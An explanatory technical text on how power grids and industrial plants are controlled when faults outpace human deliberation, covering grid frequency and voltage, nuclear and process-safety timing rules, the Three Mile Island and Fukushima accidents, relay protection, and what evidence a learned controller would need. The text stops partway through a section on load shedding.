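# Controlling power grids and industrial plants when there is no time to deliberate

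## How grids and plants are controlled, and how long each decision can wait

A power grid connects power stations to customers through high-voltage transmission lines and the lower-voltage distribution lines that branch off them. The wires store no useful energy, so generators and batteries have to supply electricity at the moment customers use it. Similarly, the equipment and staff of an industrial plant, such as a refinery, a chemical works or a nuclear power station, have to keep temperatures, pressures and flows within limits while heat and material move through the plant. Faults are routine in both grids and plants, and most do no harm because a device or a person corrects them in time.

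Some faults develop faster than a person can think. Engineers choose the responses to these faults in advance and build them into device settings, automatic schemes and written procedures. This leaves little or no room for deliberation, meaning weighing options after an event has begun. The system operator is the organisation whose control room keeps a grid within its limits. An operator is a person on shift in that control room or in the control room of a plant.

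### Frequency and voltage

Most large grids carry alternating current, which swings back and forth 50 times a second in Europe and 60 times a second in North America. This rate is the frequency, measured in hertz (Hz). Conventional generators have heavy rotors that spin in step with the frequency and with one another across the whole connected network. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a training text from the body that sets reliability standards for North American grids, describes each such network as a single large machine.

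When a large power station disconnects, customers go on drawing nearly the same power. For the first moments, the rotors of the remaining generators make up the shortfall from their kinetic energy, so they slow down and frequency falls. If generation exceeds demand, the rotors speed up and frequency rises. Frequency is therefore a continuous measure of the balance between generation and demand. It is nearly the same everywhere on the network, so a device in one town can detect a shortage hundreds of kilometres away without a message from a control room.

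Machines tolerate only small departures from normal frequency. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official 2004 report on the failure that cut power across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, large deviations cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades. Generators disconnect automatically when frequency strays too far, which protects the machine but worsens the power shortage. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), the rulebook for Europe's transmission system operators, sets the normal range in continental Europe at 49.95 to 50.05 Hz. After the largest sudden loss that operators plan for, it allows frequency to dip briefly by 0.8 Hz, but frequency should then settle within 0.2 Hz of normal.

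Voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that moves back and forth between equipment and the electric and magnetic fields around it, doing no net work. Engineers measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). By convention, capacitors produce reactive power, which raises voltage, and coils absorb it, which lowers voltage. Motors contain many coils, so a busy industrial district tends to lower its local voltage.

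A transmission line produces and absorbs reactive power at the same time. Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout*, a 2026 lecture on the power failure in Spain and Portugal, that the amount a line produces depends on the square of its voltage, which hardly changes, while the amount it absorbs depends on the square of its current, which changes a great deal. A heavily loaded line therefore lowers voltage, and a lightly loaded one raises it. Anything that reduces the load on the lines, including the disconnection of a power station, can raise voltage.

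The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force noted that reactive power also travels only relatively short distances when lines are heavily loaded. A distant generator with spare capacity can help restore frequency, but it can do very little for a sagging voltage, which has to be corrected by nearby equipment. Conventional generators adjust their reactive output smoothly, and system operators can also switch banks of capacitors or coils in and out in steps. Inverters, the power electronics that connect solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines to the grid, can do the same job as the generators where the rules require it.

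Voltage that falls too low harms motors and electronics, and the decline can accelerate until the voltage collapses. If voltage rises too high, insulation fails and arcs form. On the highest-voltage lines in continental Europe, the permitted range is 0.90 to 1.05 times nominal, or 360 to 420 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt network. The European Commission lets Spain raise the upper limit to 1.0875 times nominal, or 435 kilovolts.

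### Layers of control

The fastest layer consists of devices that act on their own local measurements. A generator's governor works much like cruise control in a car. When frequency drops, it feeds the turbine more steam, water or gas. NERC gives a typical setting at which a frequency error of 5%, or 3 Hz on a 60 Hz grid, would call for the generator's full output, so a drop of 0.1 Hz calls for extra output equal to about 3% of that. Because the extra output lasts only as long as the error does, governors halt a fall in frequency but cannot bring it back to normal.

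European system operators buy this kind of response in advance as frequency containment reserves. According to ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, suppliers include hydroelectric plants, batteries and flexible demand. The reserves must be fully active within 30 seconds in continental Europe, and within 10 seconds under the European Commission's 2017 rules for Great Britain.

Relays belong to the same layer. A relay measures a local quantity, such as current, voltage or frequency, and disconnects equipment when that quantity passes a set limit. Most relays protect a particular line or machine. Others protect the whole grid by deliberately disconnecting customers when frequency falls to a chosen value, which is called load shedding.

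Central automatic control sits above these devices. A computer at the system operator collects measurements of frequency and of flows on the lines to neighbouring areas, calculates its own area's imbalance, and sends corrections to selected power stations. In a worked example from NERC, an area has arranged to import 300 MW but is importing 310 MW, while frequency is slightly high at 60.01 Hz. The area is taking 10 MW too much, but the high frequency offsets 5 MW of that, so it should generate 5 MW more. Measurements arrive every two to six seconds and power stations take time to respond, so this layer can't help in the first moments after a fault. It is used to return frequency to normal over the following minutes.

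The next decisions fall to control room operators, who watch flows and voltages, switch equipment, call up slower reserves and instruct power stations to change output. Under NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard, companies that receive such an instruction must comply unless it is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. European system operators must simulate possible equipment losses at least every 15 minutes, and North American ones must assess the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020), guidance from a regional reliability body, describes the North American assessment as a human one, in which software computes the consequences of each loss and a person judges the result.

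Planners decide, from a year to an hour ahead, which power stations will run, which lines can be out for maintenance, how much power may cross a given corridor and how to set the relays. Their choices also affect how long the other layers of control have to act. Keeping more heavy rotors turning, for example, gives those layers more time because frequency falls more slowly after the same loss of generation.

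Plants are controlled in much the same way. Relief valves and local controllers respond to pressure or temperature at one point, a central control system holds the process at its targets, and a separate safety system shuts the plant down if a limit is passed. Operators supervise, and engineers write the limits and procedures beforehand. A large difference is that most plants can be made safe by shutting them down, although a nuclear reactor or a hot chemical process still needs cooling afterwards. A grid has no equivalent safe state, because shutting it down causes the blackout that its controls are meant to prevent.

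### The N-1 rule and why a cascade falls outside it

System operators assume that any piece of equipment may fail at any moment. The N-1 rule therefore requires that, when all N elements of the grid are in service, the loss of any one of them, such as a line, a transformer or the largest generator, leave the rest within their limits. The rule costs money every hour because operators must leave spare capacity on lines that could otherwise carry more power.

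After an element of the grid fails, the operators have to prepare for a new worst case. North American policy at the time of the 2003 blackout gave them at most 30 minutes to return the grid to a state that could survive the next loss. European rules call for a return to normal "as soon as possible", with no fixed time limit, and exempt the system operator from the N-1 rule for as long as it takes to prepare and carry out the correction.

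In a few areas, such as dense cities, operators extend the rule and run the grid so that it can survive two simultaneous losses. The European Commission requires system operators to add multiple failures with a common cause to their list when weather or operating conditions make them much more likely, for example when a storm threatens two lines on the same towers. But nobody can check every combination, because a grid with 5,000 elements has 5,000 single losses to simulate, about 12.5 million pairs and about 21 billion triples.

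A cascade is a sequence of disconnections in which each one makes the next more likely. When one line fails, its power shifts to neighbouring lines. If one of those overloads and disconnects, the remaining lines have to carry even more. The N-1 calculation removes one element from a healthy grid and assumes that operators will have time to readjust before another fails. In a cascade, the next element disconnects before they can do so. In April 2025, according to Bialek, the grids of Spain and Portugal went from the first power-station disconnection to total collapse in less than a minute and a half. No control room can restore N-1 security that quickly.

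NERC defines a cascade as an uncontrolled succession of losses that cannot be kept from spreading "beyond an area predetermined by studies", according to *Cascading* in the online glossary ps-wiki. An event that stays within the area planners had computed does not count as a cascade, even if it is serious. Multiplying the small probabilities of the individual losses together would be a mistake, because that assumes the losses are independent. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force warned that several failures in one area are likely to be connected.

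### How long a decision can wait

Whether a person can decide anything depends on two quantities. The time available is how long remains before harm becomes unavoidable. The time required is how long it takes to detect the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. A person can decide only if

time available > time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act.

The last term is easy to forget. An operator who decides in ten seconds still has to wait for a power station that needs ten minutes to raise its output.

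European rules on overloaded lines apply this test almost word for word. A line can carry more than its normal limit for a while, because the metal takes time to heat up and sag. System operators may rely on that margin after a failure if they have prepared a correction and can complete it within the time the overload is allowed to last. If a line can stand an overload for 20 minutes, they can wait to see whether the failure happens when the correction takes 12 minutes, but must act beforehand when it takes 25. North American rules also set a maximum time for which a system operator may exceed the most critical limits before the risk becomes unacceptable. That time can never be longer than 30 minutes, according to ps-wiki's *Interconnection Reliability Operating Limit*, and for some limits it is shorter.

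The table below gives typical figures. Those for clearing faults and for plants are rough engineering values, and individual installations vary a good deal.

| Event or action | Typical time | What responds |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting a short-circuited transmission line | About 0.1 second; a few tenths if backup equipment has to do it | Relay and circuit breaker |
| Generators falling out of step with one another | A fraction of a second to several seconds | Relays, automatic schemes |
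| Frequency reaching its lowest point after the loss of a large generator | About 10 seconds (western United States) | Rotor inertia, governors |
| Containment reserves fully active | 10 to 30 seconds | Governors, batteries, flexible demand |
| Automatic reserves that restore frequency | Up to 5 minutes (Europe) | Central computer |
| Reserves activated by hand | Up to 12.5 minutes (Europe) | Operators |
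| Rearranging flows after a failure | Several minutes to 30 minutes | Operators |
| Surge of pressure or power in a plant | Seconds | Relief valves, automatic shutdown |
| Loss of cooling after a plant has shut down | Tens of minutes to many hours | Automatic cooling, then operators |

The two European reserve figures come from the *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops*, which covers the platforms that system operators use to share reserves across borders.

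Short circuits are the clearest case of a problem that people cannot act on in time. European system operators must calculate how long a fault can last before the grid loses stability, and make sure their equipment disconnects it sooner. The grid can lose stability within a few cycles of the current, each lasting a fiftieth or sixtieth of a second. People usually have time to act in the cases at the bottom of the table, and nuclear designers commonly use a 30-minute convention to decide which actions they can leave to operators. The difficult cases are those that allow between about ten seconds and ten minutes, when an operator may well notice that something is wrong but be unable to finish the calculation in time.

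### Four kinds of response

Designers can shorten the time a response takes by doing part of the work before the event. Responses fall into four kinds, depending on how much of that work designers do beforehand.

A fixed local rule requires only detection and action, without communication or diagnosis. An under-frequency relay, for example, disconnects its block of customers when the measured frequency falls below a set threshold, whatever caused the shortage. It does this even in the rare cases where disconnecting those customers makes matters worse.

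With a pre-computed response, engineers study a specific event in advance and store the remedy. A remedial action scheme does this automatically. For example, if a particular pair of lines fails while carrying more than a stated amount, the scheme might immediately disconnect a particular generator. It can use measurements from distant places and can be far better suited to the event than a local rule, but it can't respond to an event that no one studied. Such schemes can also malfunction, and the European Commission requires system operators to assess the consequences of a malfunction at the design stage.

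A written procedure shortens the decision, but a person must still detect the problem, diagnose it and act in real time. NERC requires system operators to start a prepared operating plan whenever they find that a limit has been exceeded, so the person on shift does not have to invent a remedy. Recognising which situation they are in can still take longer than all the other steps combined when hundreds of alarms arrive at once.

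The remaining possibility is to compute a choice during the event. A person or program assesses the current state of the grid, compares possible actions and picks one. Only this kind of decision involves deliberation, and only this kind can produce a sensible response to a situation nobody foresaw. An experienced operator takes minutes to work through an unfamiliar fault, while software can choose an action in well under a second. Such software includes learned controllers, whose rule for choosing actions comes from training on data or simulations. The rule is fixed before the event, but no engineer has written out the actions it will lead to. Software can act in time in some cases where a person could not, but in those cases no person has time to check its choice before it takes effect.

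Central automatic control does not fit neatly into this scheme. Like a relay, it applies a fixed formula, but it uses measurements from a whole region and recalculates every few seconds as long as the grid is running.

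## How plant designers decide which safety actions must be automatic

For every fault they foresee, a plant's designers must decide whether equipment or a person will make the plant safe. British and other European nuclear regulators expect equipment to handle roughly the first 30 minutes. The US regulator asks designers to compare the time available with the time required. Chemical and oil companies also start from the time available, but add a numerical target for how reliably the response must work.

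### The 30-minute rule

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses designs against a list of safety principles. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), ONR's guide for its inspectors, explains the two that concern timing. Under principle ESS.8, safety systems should start automatically, with no human action needed, when a fault is fast-acting, which typically means it needs a response in less than 30 minutes. Principle ESS.9 applies where people have to support a safety system later. The company must show that the system can first work without help from people for long enough, normally about 30 minutes. A tank of emergency cooling water, for example, should hold enough that nobody has to start another supply early in the accident.

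Nobody derived the 30 minutes from measurements of how fast operators work. According to ONR, any such estimate would differ from one fault and one plant to the next. The reason for the rule is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face a large number of alarms and do not yet understand the situation. Thirty minutes is also only a minimum. If analysis shows that a crew needs 40 minutes to diagnose a fault and plan a response, the company has to allow 40. The requirement amounts to

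latest safe start > max(30 minutes, time to detect, diagnose and plan) + time to act,

where the latest safe start is the last moment at which the safety system can begin working and still bring the plant to a safe state. Suppose a crew needs 12 minutes to understand a fault and 5 minutes to start a pump. The company may assume that the pump is running after 35 minutes, not after 17. If the plant needs the pump at 25 minutes, the design should start it automatically.

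Regulators start the 30-minute period at different moments. WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, counts from the event that starts the accident. ONR, the UK nuclear regulator, counts from when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. If a pipe cracks at noon and the first alarm sounds at 12:10, the WENRA period ends at 12:30, when the operators have had only 20 minutes' warning, and the UK period ends at 12:40. In practice, the two periods often end at nearly the same time because many faults set off an alarm almost at once. WENRA's rule covers only reactors, while the UK principles also cover other nuclear facilities.

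ONR accepts several exceptions. A crane driver can respond to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already at the controls and the right action is always to stop. At a nuclear chemical plant the response may be to evacuate, which can also take less time. Older plants may rely on earlier operator action if the company shows why automation is not reasonably practicable. The rule also doesn't apply to studies of severe accidents or estimates of overall risk, which use the most realistic times available. WENRA allows early operator actions if the company justifies them and crews practise them regularly on a full simulator.

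During the 30 minutes, the rule allows operators to start a safety system before it starts automatically and to step in if it fails to work. But the design should make it impossible for them to disable or weaken a working safety system in that period while a protection signal still requires it.

### The US comparison of times

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan* (2016), a company that wants to rely on a human action must show that the time available exceeds the time required, and that operators can perform the action correctly and reliably before that time runs out. The commission sets no fixed minimum time. Engineers calculate the time available from how the plant behaves. They estimate the time required by adding up the times for small steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, choosing a procedure and checking that a valve is open. They then add a margin, which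 may equal the longest time needed to recover from any single plausible error.

The company has to test these estimates by having crews carry out the action in real time on a simulator of the plant. The crews' average time must not exceed the estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must fit within the time available. The NRC looks more closely when the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes. If the crews cannot meet these requirements, the company has to change the design and should consider automation.

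This test is stricter than asking whether a person could do the job. The NRC's draft guide on fires, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, defines a feasible action as one operators can complete in time and a reliable action as one that different crews can repeat dependably under varying conditions. An action that succeeds once in three attempts is feasible but not necessarily reliable.

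US engineers also have an industry standard for these decisions, the American Nuclear Society's ANS-58.8. An early version, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), gave designers criteria for deciding whether an operator could perform an action or the plant needed automatic protection or a redesign. The current version, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), sets out methods for calculating, validating and tracking response times. The NRC accepts the way an earlier edition divided tasks into steps but warns that that edition's times may not suit modern control rooms, because researchers validated them on analogue controls.

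In 1978 NRC took up the question of whether to set its own time criterion and require more automation. The estimate in NRC's *Item B-17* assumed that automatic safety controls fail about once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 demands in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later on. On these assumptions, more automation across 143 plants would have cost about $72 million and avoided 7,800 man-rem (the total radiation dose summed over everyone exposed), or roughly $9,000 per man-rem. The staff gave the issue medium priority and warned that a better analysis could change the result by a factor of 10 to 100. NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements because it judged that better training, simulators, procedures and plant-by-plant risk studies had dealt with the concern.

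The US method can therefore accept a quick, simple action that the 30-minute rule would normally exclude, but it depends more heavily on the estimates. Crews in a simulator know that an emergency is coming, so they may respond faster than a crew taken by surprise at four in the morning. The 30-minute rule requires more equipment and gives some protection against such errors.

### Safety systems in process plants

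A refinery or chemical works can become dangerous in much less than 30 minutes, so its engineers calculate the time available for each hazard. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines process safety time as the time from a failure in the process or its controls to the hazardous event if nothing intervenes. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022), a briefing note for safety engineers, counts only from the trip point, the measured value at which the safety system responds. Dearden's definition is more useful for design because the system cannot act before that point.

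The equipment that responds is a safety instrumented system, which consists of sensors, a logic unit that compares their readings with a limit, and final elements such as valves or motor switches. Each job it performs, such as stopping the feed when the temperature is too high, is a safety instrumented function. The international standard for these systems is IEC 61511. India adopted its first edition unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2003), and a later edition keeps the same basic scheme.

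Under the standard, engineers first list the hazardous events and estimate how often each would occur without the safety system. They divide this frequency by the frequency they are prepared to tolerate to get the risk reduction that the protection must supply. The share of this reduction assigned to a safety instrumented function determines its integrity level. For functions that act only when something goes wrong, the levels are as follows.

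| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Level 4 is rare in process plants. The performance it requires is hard to achieve and maintain for decades, so under the standard, designers should avoid it where they can by making the process itself safer or adding other layers of protection.

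Engineers can credit a plant's ordinary control system with only a little risk reduction in this calculation. Unless they build it to the safety standard, they must assume that it reduces risk by a factor of less than 10 and that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours (about 11 years) on average.

Designers keep the control and safety systems separate mainly because a failure of ordinary control may cause the emergency. Suppose both systems read the same temperature sensor and it sticks at a low value. The controller then adds heat, and the safety system does not act. Separate sensors and valves prevent this, although two sensors of the same type can still clog in the same way. The standard allows the systems to share a device only if analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

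After a safety system trips and puts the process in a safe state, the process must normally stay there until someone resets the system. The design must also normally include a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that works without the logic unit, so that operators can shut the process down even if the software has failed.

### A reactor that overheats

Consider a chemical reactor that suffers damage at 200 °C. Its safety system trips at 180 °C by closing the valve that supplies the reacting material, and during the worst fault the temperature rises by 4 °C a minute. The time available after the trip point is

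(200 − 180) ÷ 4 = 5 minutes, or 300 seconds.

The sensor takes 5 seconds to register the change, the logic unit takes 1 second and the valve takes 15 seconds to close. The automatic response therefore takes 21 seconds, during which the temperature rises by about 1.4 °C. If an operator needs 10 minutes to notice the alarm, diagnose the fault and close the valve, the reactor passes 200 °C five minutes before the operator finishes, so the function has to be automatic.

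An earlier alarm could give the operator more time. It would have to sound at 160 °C to allow 10 minutes, which works only if the reactor normally runs well below that temperature. To allow 30 minutes, it would have to sound at 80 °C.

It also matters when the clock starts. If cooling fails while the reactor is at 160 °C, the full process safety time is 10 minutes, but half of it has passed by the time the safety system trips. An engineer who compared the response with the full 10 minutes would overestimate the margin. The calculation also assumes steady heating, whereas many reactions speed up as they get hotter. If the heating rate doubled with every 10 °C rise, a common rule of thumb, the reactor would reach 200 °C about 2.7 minutes after passing the trip point, which would still give the automatic loop enough time.

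Engineers often require the response to take less than half the time available, or 150 seconds here. Dearden criticises this 50% rule because it ignores how long the equipment has to last and how likely it is to slow down as valves stick and deposits build up on sensors. A response that only just meets the rule can double in length before it is too late, which over ten years allows growth of about 7% a year. Dearden would instead estimate how much each part will slow and check that the total still fits at the end of its service life. In this reactor, the valve could become almost 20 times slower before the response came too late. A loop that took 140 of the 300 seconds when new would also pass the 50% rule, but it would need much more attention if its valve handled a liquid that forms crystals.

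How reliable the loop has to be depends on how often the fault occurs and how often the company will tolerate the damage, not on how fast the loop must act. Suppose the worst fault occurs once in ten years and the company will tolerate one damaged reactor in 5,000 years. The loop may then fail no more than once in 500 demands, which is a risk reduction factor of 500 and falls in integrity level 2.

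### Should operators be able to stop a safety system?

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the best-known argument for preventing operators from intervening. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) gives a preliminary chronology. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the steam generators lost their water supply. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling circuit, a relief valve opened within 6 seconds, and the reactor shut down automatically within 12. The relief valve should then have closed but stuck open, so cooling water escaped. After 2 minutes, falling pressure automatically started pumps that injected water into the circuit.

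Operators stopped one injection pump at about 4½ minutes and a second at about 10½. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates pressure in the circuit. The level was high because steam forming elsewhere in the circuit was pushing water into the tank, but they took it to mean that the circuit had too much water. They had been trained never to let the tank fill completely. A panel light also led them to think the relief valve had closed, but the light showed only that the valve's electric power had gone off.

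The operators restarted injection but ran it only intermittently. The core began to heat up after about 1¾ hours, and nobody closed off the leaking valve until about 2 hours 20 minutes into the accident. Part of the core melted, although NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects from the small radioactive releases. The accident would have remained minor if they had left the pumps running.

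The kind of lock ONR now expects would have blocked both pump stoppages, because pressure stayed below the level that had started the pumps. It might not have been enough alone, since the leak continued long after the first half-hour. On 5 April 1979, NRC ordered operators of similar reactors not to override automatic safety actions and to use measured conditions instead to decide when to end injection. Crews had to keep the pumps running for at least 20 minutes and until the water was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below boiling, unless the low-pressure pumps had taken over and the plant had been stable for 20 minutes.

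The same accident is also evidence against trusting automatic actions. A pump started automatically and moved radioactive water from the containment building to a neighbouring building, where some of it overflowed. Gas escaping from that water was the main source of the radioactive release outside the plant.

Frequent false trips can also teach operators to stop a safety action when it is really needed. NRC's *Issue 8* describes frequent unneeded starts of emergency water injection at US reactors in the 1970s. Operators usually stopped the injection within 1 to 8 minutes because it added boron that they later had to remove. New written conditions for stopping did not fully solve the problem, and operators at the Surry plant in 1980 and the Robinson plant in 1981 still ended injection in less than 2 minutes. At Robinson, the conditions were in the emergency procedure, which operators would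 open only after deciding that the start was genuine. A physical lock would have prevented the quick stops but made every false start last longer. Removing the causes of false trips is better, and IEC 61511 requires designers to state the highest rate of false trips they will accept.

Faults that the designers did not foresee are harder to deal with. After the tsunami of March 2011, Unit 1 of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan lost its electricity supplies. Its isolation condenser, a cooling device, had valves that were meant to close if one of its pipes broke. According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014), the control circuit responded to a loss of its own power as it would to a broken pipe and signaled all four valves to close. The reactor lost essentially all its cooling. Control room operators took about three hours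 to be sure of this, because their instruments had lost power too. In Unit 2, a different cooling system had been started just before the power failed. Its valves stayed open, and it ran for almost three days.

The designers of Unit 1 had chosen closed valves as the safe state, which is right when a pipe breaks but dangerous when the reactor has no other cooling. A rule against overriding correct safety actions helps little with such a fault, because equipment that blocks an operator relies on the same signals that may be wrong. The case for preventing operators from overriding a safety action is strongest when a needless action does little harm, such as injecting water into a reactor that already has enough. When a needless action could itself be dangerous, operators need an independent way to check what the equipment has done and a way to reverse it.

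### What a learned controller would have to show

A company could use a learned controller for ordinary control and keep a conventional safety system as a backup. It could then claim a risk reduction factor below 10 for the learned controller, as for any ordinary controller. Relying on the learned controller for a safety function would require much more evidence.

The controller would first have to respond in time under the worst conditions, including when its computer is busy or a sensor reading is missing. In the reactor example, the valve takes most of the 21 seconds, so computing speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, and reliability is a larger one. If a controller passes n independent tests without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its probability of failure is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails no more than once in 500 demands would take about 1,500 successful tests.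 Showing that its probability of failure is below the upper limits for levels 3 and 4 would take about 3,000 and 30,000 tests, respectively.

A simulator could run that many tests quickly, but the results would apply to a real plant only if the simulated faults resembled the real ones in kind and frequency. An error in the simulator would affect every test. Retraining would produce a different controller, which would need new tests.

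Conventional software has some of the same problems, and the standard acknowledges that engineers can assess many design errors only by judgement. Engineers reduce the risk by writing a specification of what the software must do and reviewing the software against it. The text adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards requires this specification to cover the trip points and the logical relationship between measurements and actions. An engineer can check a rule such as "close the valve at 180 °C" in a minute, but a learned controller's rule may consist of millions of numbers, and no equivalent check exists for most of them.

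The safety controller would also need to be independent of the ordinary one. Separate sensors and valves would not be enough if engineers had trained both controllers on the same flawed simulator, because both could then misjudge the same situation. Designers would also have to show how often the safety controller trips unnecessarily, give it a defined safe state and provide a manual shutdown that bypasses it. There is little regulatory experience to draw on. ONR (2026) reported on a UK nuclear trial with two applications, both of which analysed images.

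A learned controller would not improve the overheating reactor's trip, because a fixed limit already works with more than four minutes to spare. It could be more useful as an early warning. If it detected a cooling fault at 150 °C, the operator would have more than 12 minutes before damage, and the fixed trip would still act at 180 °C if the warning never came. A company might also put a safety filter between the controller and the plant, as a separate check that can block a proposed action. The case for giving a learned controller the safety function itself is better when the right action depends on many measurements at once and no fixed limit gives a safe response, although engineers would also find the controller hardest to test in those conditions.

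## Automatic protection of the grid: relays, load shedding and remedial schemes

A grid has no safe state to fall back on, so its automatic protection disconnects a small part to keep the rest running. It uses short-circuit relays, automatic load shedding and remedial action schemes. The table gives typical delays.

| Mechanism | Input | Logic | Output | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
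| Short-circuit relay | Voltage and current on one line | Compare with a set limit | Opens the line's circuit breakers | 0.07 to 0.1 second | Trips a healthy line when voltage is very low |
| Automatic load shedding | Local frequency | Compare with a threshold | Disconnects a block of customers | A few tenths of a second below the threshold | Sheds too much or too little |
| Remedial action scheme | Faults, flows and open lines across a region | Look up the stored response | Disconnects chosen generators or customers | About 0.1 second in fast schemes | Is not armed, or meets an event nobody studied |

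### Clearing a short circuit

Lightning, a fallen tree or broken insulation can cause a fault by connecting a line to the ground or to another conductor. The current then rises to many times its normal value, and the voltage near the fault collapses. Most high-voltage lines have distance relays, which divide the voltage at one end of the line by the current to get an impedance. Each kilometre of line adds a roughly fixed amount of impedance, so a low value indicates a nearby fault.

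Engineers typically set a distance relay to trip at once for faults in about the first 80% of the line, called Zone 1. They leave out the far end because a small measuring error there could make the relay trip for a fault on the next line. For faults beyond Zone 1, the relay trips only after a few tenths of a second, so that relays closer to the fault can act first.

The *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019) by National Grid ESO, then Britain's system operator, describes a normal case. Lightning hit a 35 km line north of London, 4.5 km from its Wymondley end. The circuit breaker there opened after 70 milliseconds and the one at the Eaton Socon end after 74. The fault was 87% of the way along the line from Eaton Socon, so a distance relay there set to cover the first 80% would have tripped only after its delay. To avoid this delay, relays on important lines usually exchange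 signals so that both ends trip at once. The line returned to service automatically about 20 seconds later, since a lightning fault normally disappears when the current stops.

### The critical clearing time

A relay has to clear a fault before nearby generators fall out of step with the grid. Let δ be the angle by which a generator's rotor leads the rest of the grid. The generator delivers electrical power of Pmax × sin δ, where Pmax depends on the voltage and on the lines that connect the generator to the grid. In steady operation, this equals Pm, the mechanical power from the turbine. A short circuit close to the generator cuts the electrical power to almost nothing, but the turbine keeps driving the rotor, so the rotor speeds up. The critical clearing time is the longest the fault can last if the generator is to recover.

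Suppose a generator is running at its full rated output with an initial angle δ0 of 30 degrees. Because sin 30° is 0.5, Pmax is twice the rated output. Suppose also that no power gets through during the fault and the network afterwards is the same as before. Once the relay clears the fault, at some angle δc, the electrical power exceeds the turbine's power and the rotor slows down. It has to lose all its extra speed before δ reaches 150 degrees. Past that angle the electrical power is again less than the turbine's, so the rotor would speed up and fall out of step.

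The equal-area criterion compares the energy that the rotor gains with the energy that the grid can take back. On a graph of power against angle, each is an area:

energy gained during the fault = Pm × (δc − δ0)

most energy the grid can take back = Pmax × (cos δc + cos δ0) − Pm × (π − δ0 − δc)

At the limit the two are equal, which gives

cos δc = (Pm ÷ Pmax) × (π − 2δ0) − cos δ0 = 0.5 × 2.094 − 0.866 = 0.181,

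so δc is 79.6 degrees. The time it takes to reach that angle depends on the inertia constant H, the number of seconds for which the rotor's kinetic energy could supply the generator's full output. With no electrical load the rotor accelerates steadily, and

δ − δ0 = π × f0 × Pm × t² ÷ (2H),

where f0 is the normal frequency and Pm is a fraction of rated output. For H = 4 s, f0 = 50 Hz, Pm = 1 and an increase of 49.6 degrees (0.865 radians), t is about 0.21 seconds.

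If the relay and breaker clear the fault in 0.1 seconds, the generator's angle grows only to 41 degrees. If the breaker sticks and backup equipment takes 0.3 seconds, the angle passes 130 degrees and the generator is lost. With half the inertia, the time limit for clearing the fault falls to 0.15 seconds. Running the generator at half output, with the same lines, raises the limit to about 0.41 seconds, so operators can gain time by reducing output before a storm.

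The calculation leaves out voltage regulators and treats the rest of the grid as immovable, so system operators use detailed simulations for real decisions. Real limits can also be much tighter. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2021), in *Upgrading PacifiCorp's Jim Bridger RAS to Include Wind Generation*, studied a coal plant in Wyoming. For a severe short circuit that removed one of its main lines, they found a critical clearing time of 6 cycles of the 60 Hz current (0.1 seconds) when the plant ran below half output, and 4 cycles (0.067 seconds) above 90%. These times are short partly because the damaged line stays out of service, which weakens the plant's connection to the grid.

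### When relays trip healthy lines

A relay can fail to trip for a real fault or trip when there is none. Suppose each relay misses one fault in 1,000. If engineers install two relays and either can trip the line, both will miss about one fault in a million, provided that their failures are independent. But a false trip by either relay will also disconnect the line. If two out of three relays must agree before the line trips, missed faults stay rare, at about three in a million, and a single faulty relay cannot trip the line.

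Voting doesn't help when every relay measures the same misleading condition. At normal voltage, a 500-kilovolt line carrying 2,000 amperes has an apparent impedance of about 144 ohms. If the voltage falls to 28% of normal and the current stays the same, the relay calculates about 40 ohms. A short circuit 120 km away would produce roughly the same value, which is inside Zone 1 on a long line.

On 13 November 2025, relays in Wyoming tripped 14 power lines that had no short circuit, according to WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026). WECC oversees grid reliability in western North America. The utility PacifiCorp had opened a 500-kilovolt line for planned work, which shifted that line's power onto a parallel one. The remaining lines could not supply enough reactive power, and the local voltage fell to 28% of normal. A relay tripped the parallel line within 0.4 seconds, and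 relays tripped the other 13 lines in the next 0.3 seconds. All the relays operated as designed.

Engineers can block a distance relay during some disturbances, but the relay may then fail to trip for a real fault. Blocking might not have saved the grid in Wyoming, because the voltage had collapsed before the first relay tripped.

### Shedding load when frequency falls

Load shedding deals with a shortage of generation across the whole grid. How fast frequency falls depends on the size of the shortage and on the kinetic energy in the rotors. If S is the total rating of the generators that are running and H is their average inertia constant, the rotors store an energy of H × S at normal frequency. This energy varies with the square of the frequency, and a shortage ΔP drains it at the rate ΔP. For small changes, this gives a form of the swing equation:

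rate of fall = f0 × ΔP ÷ (2 × H × S)

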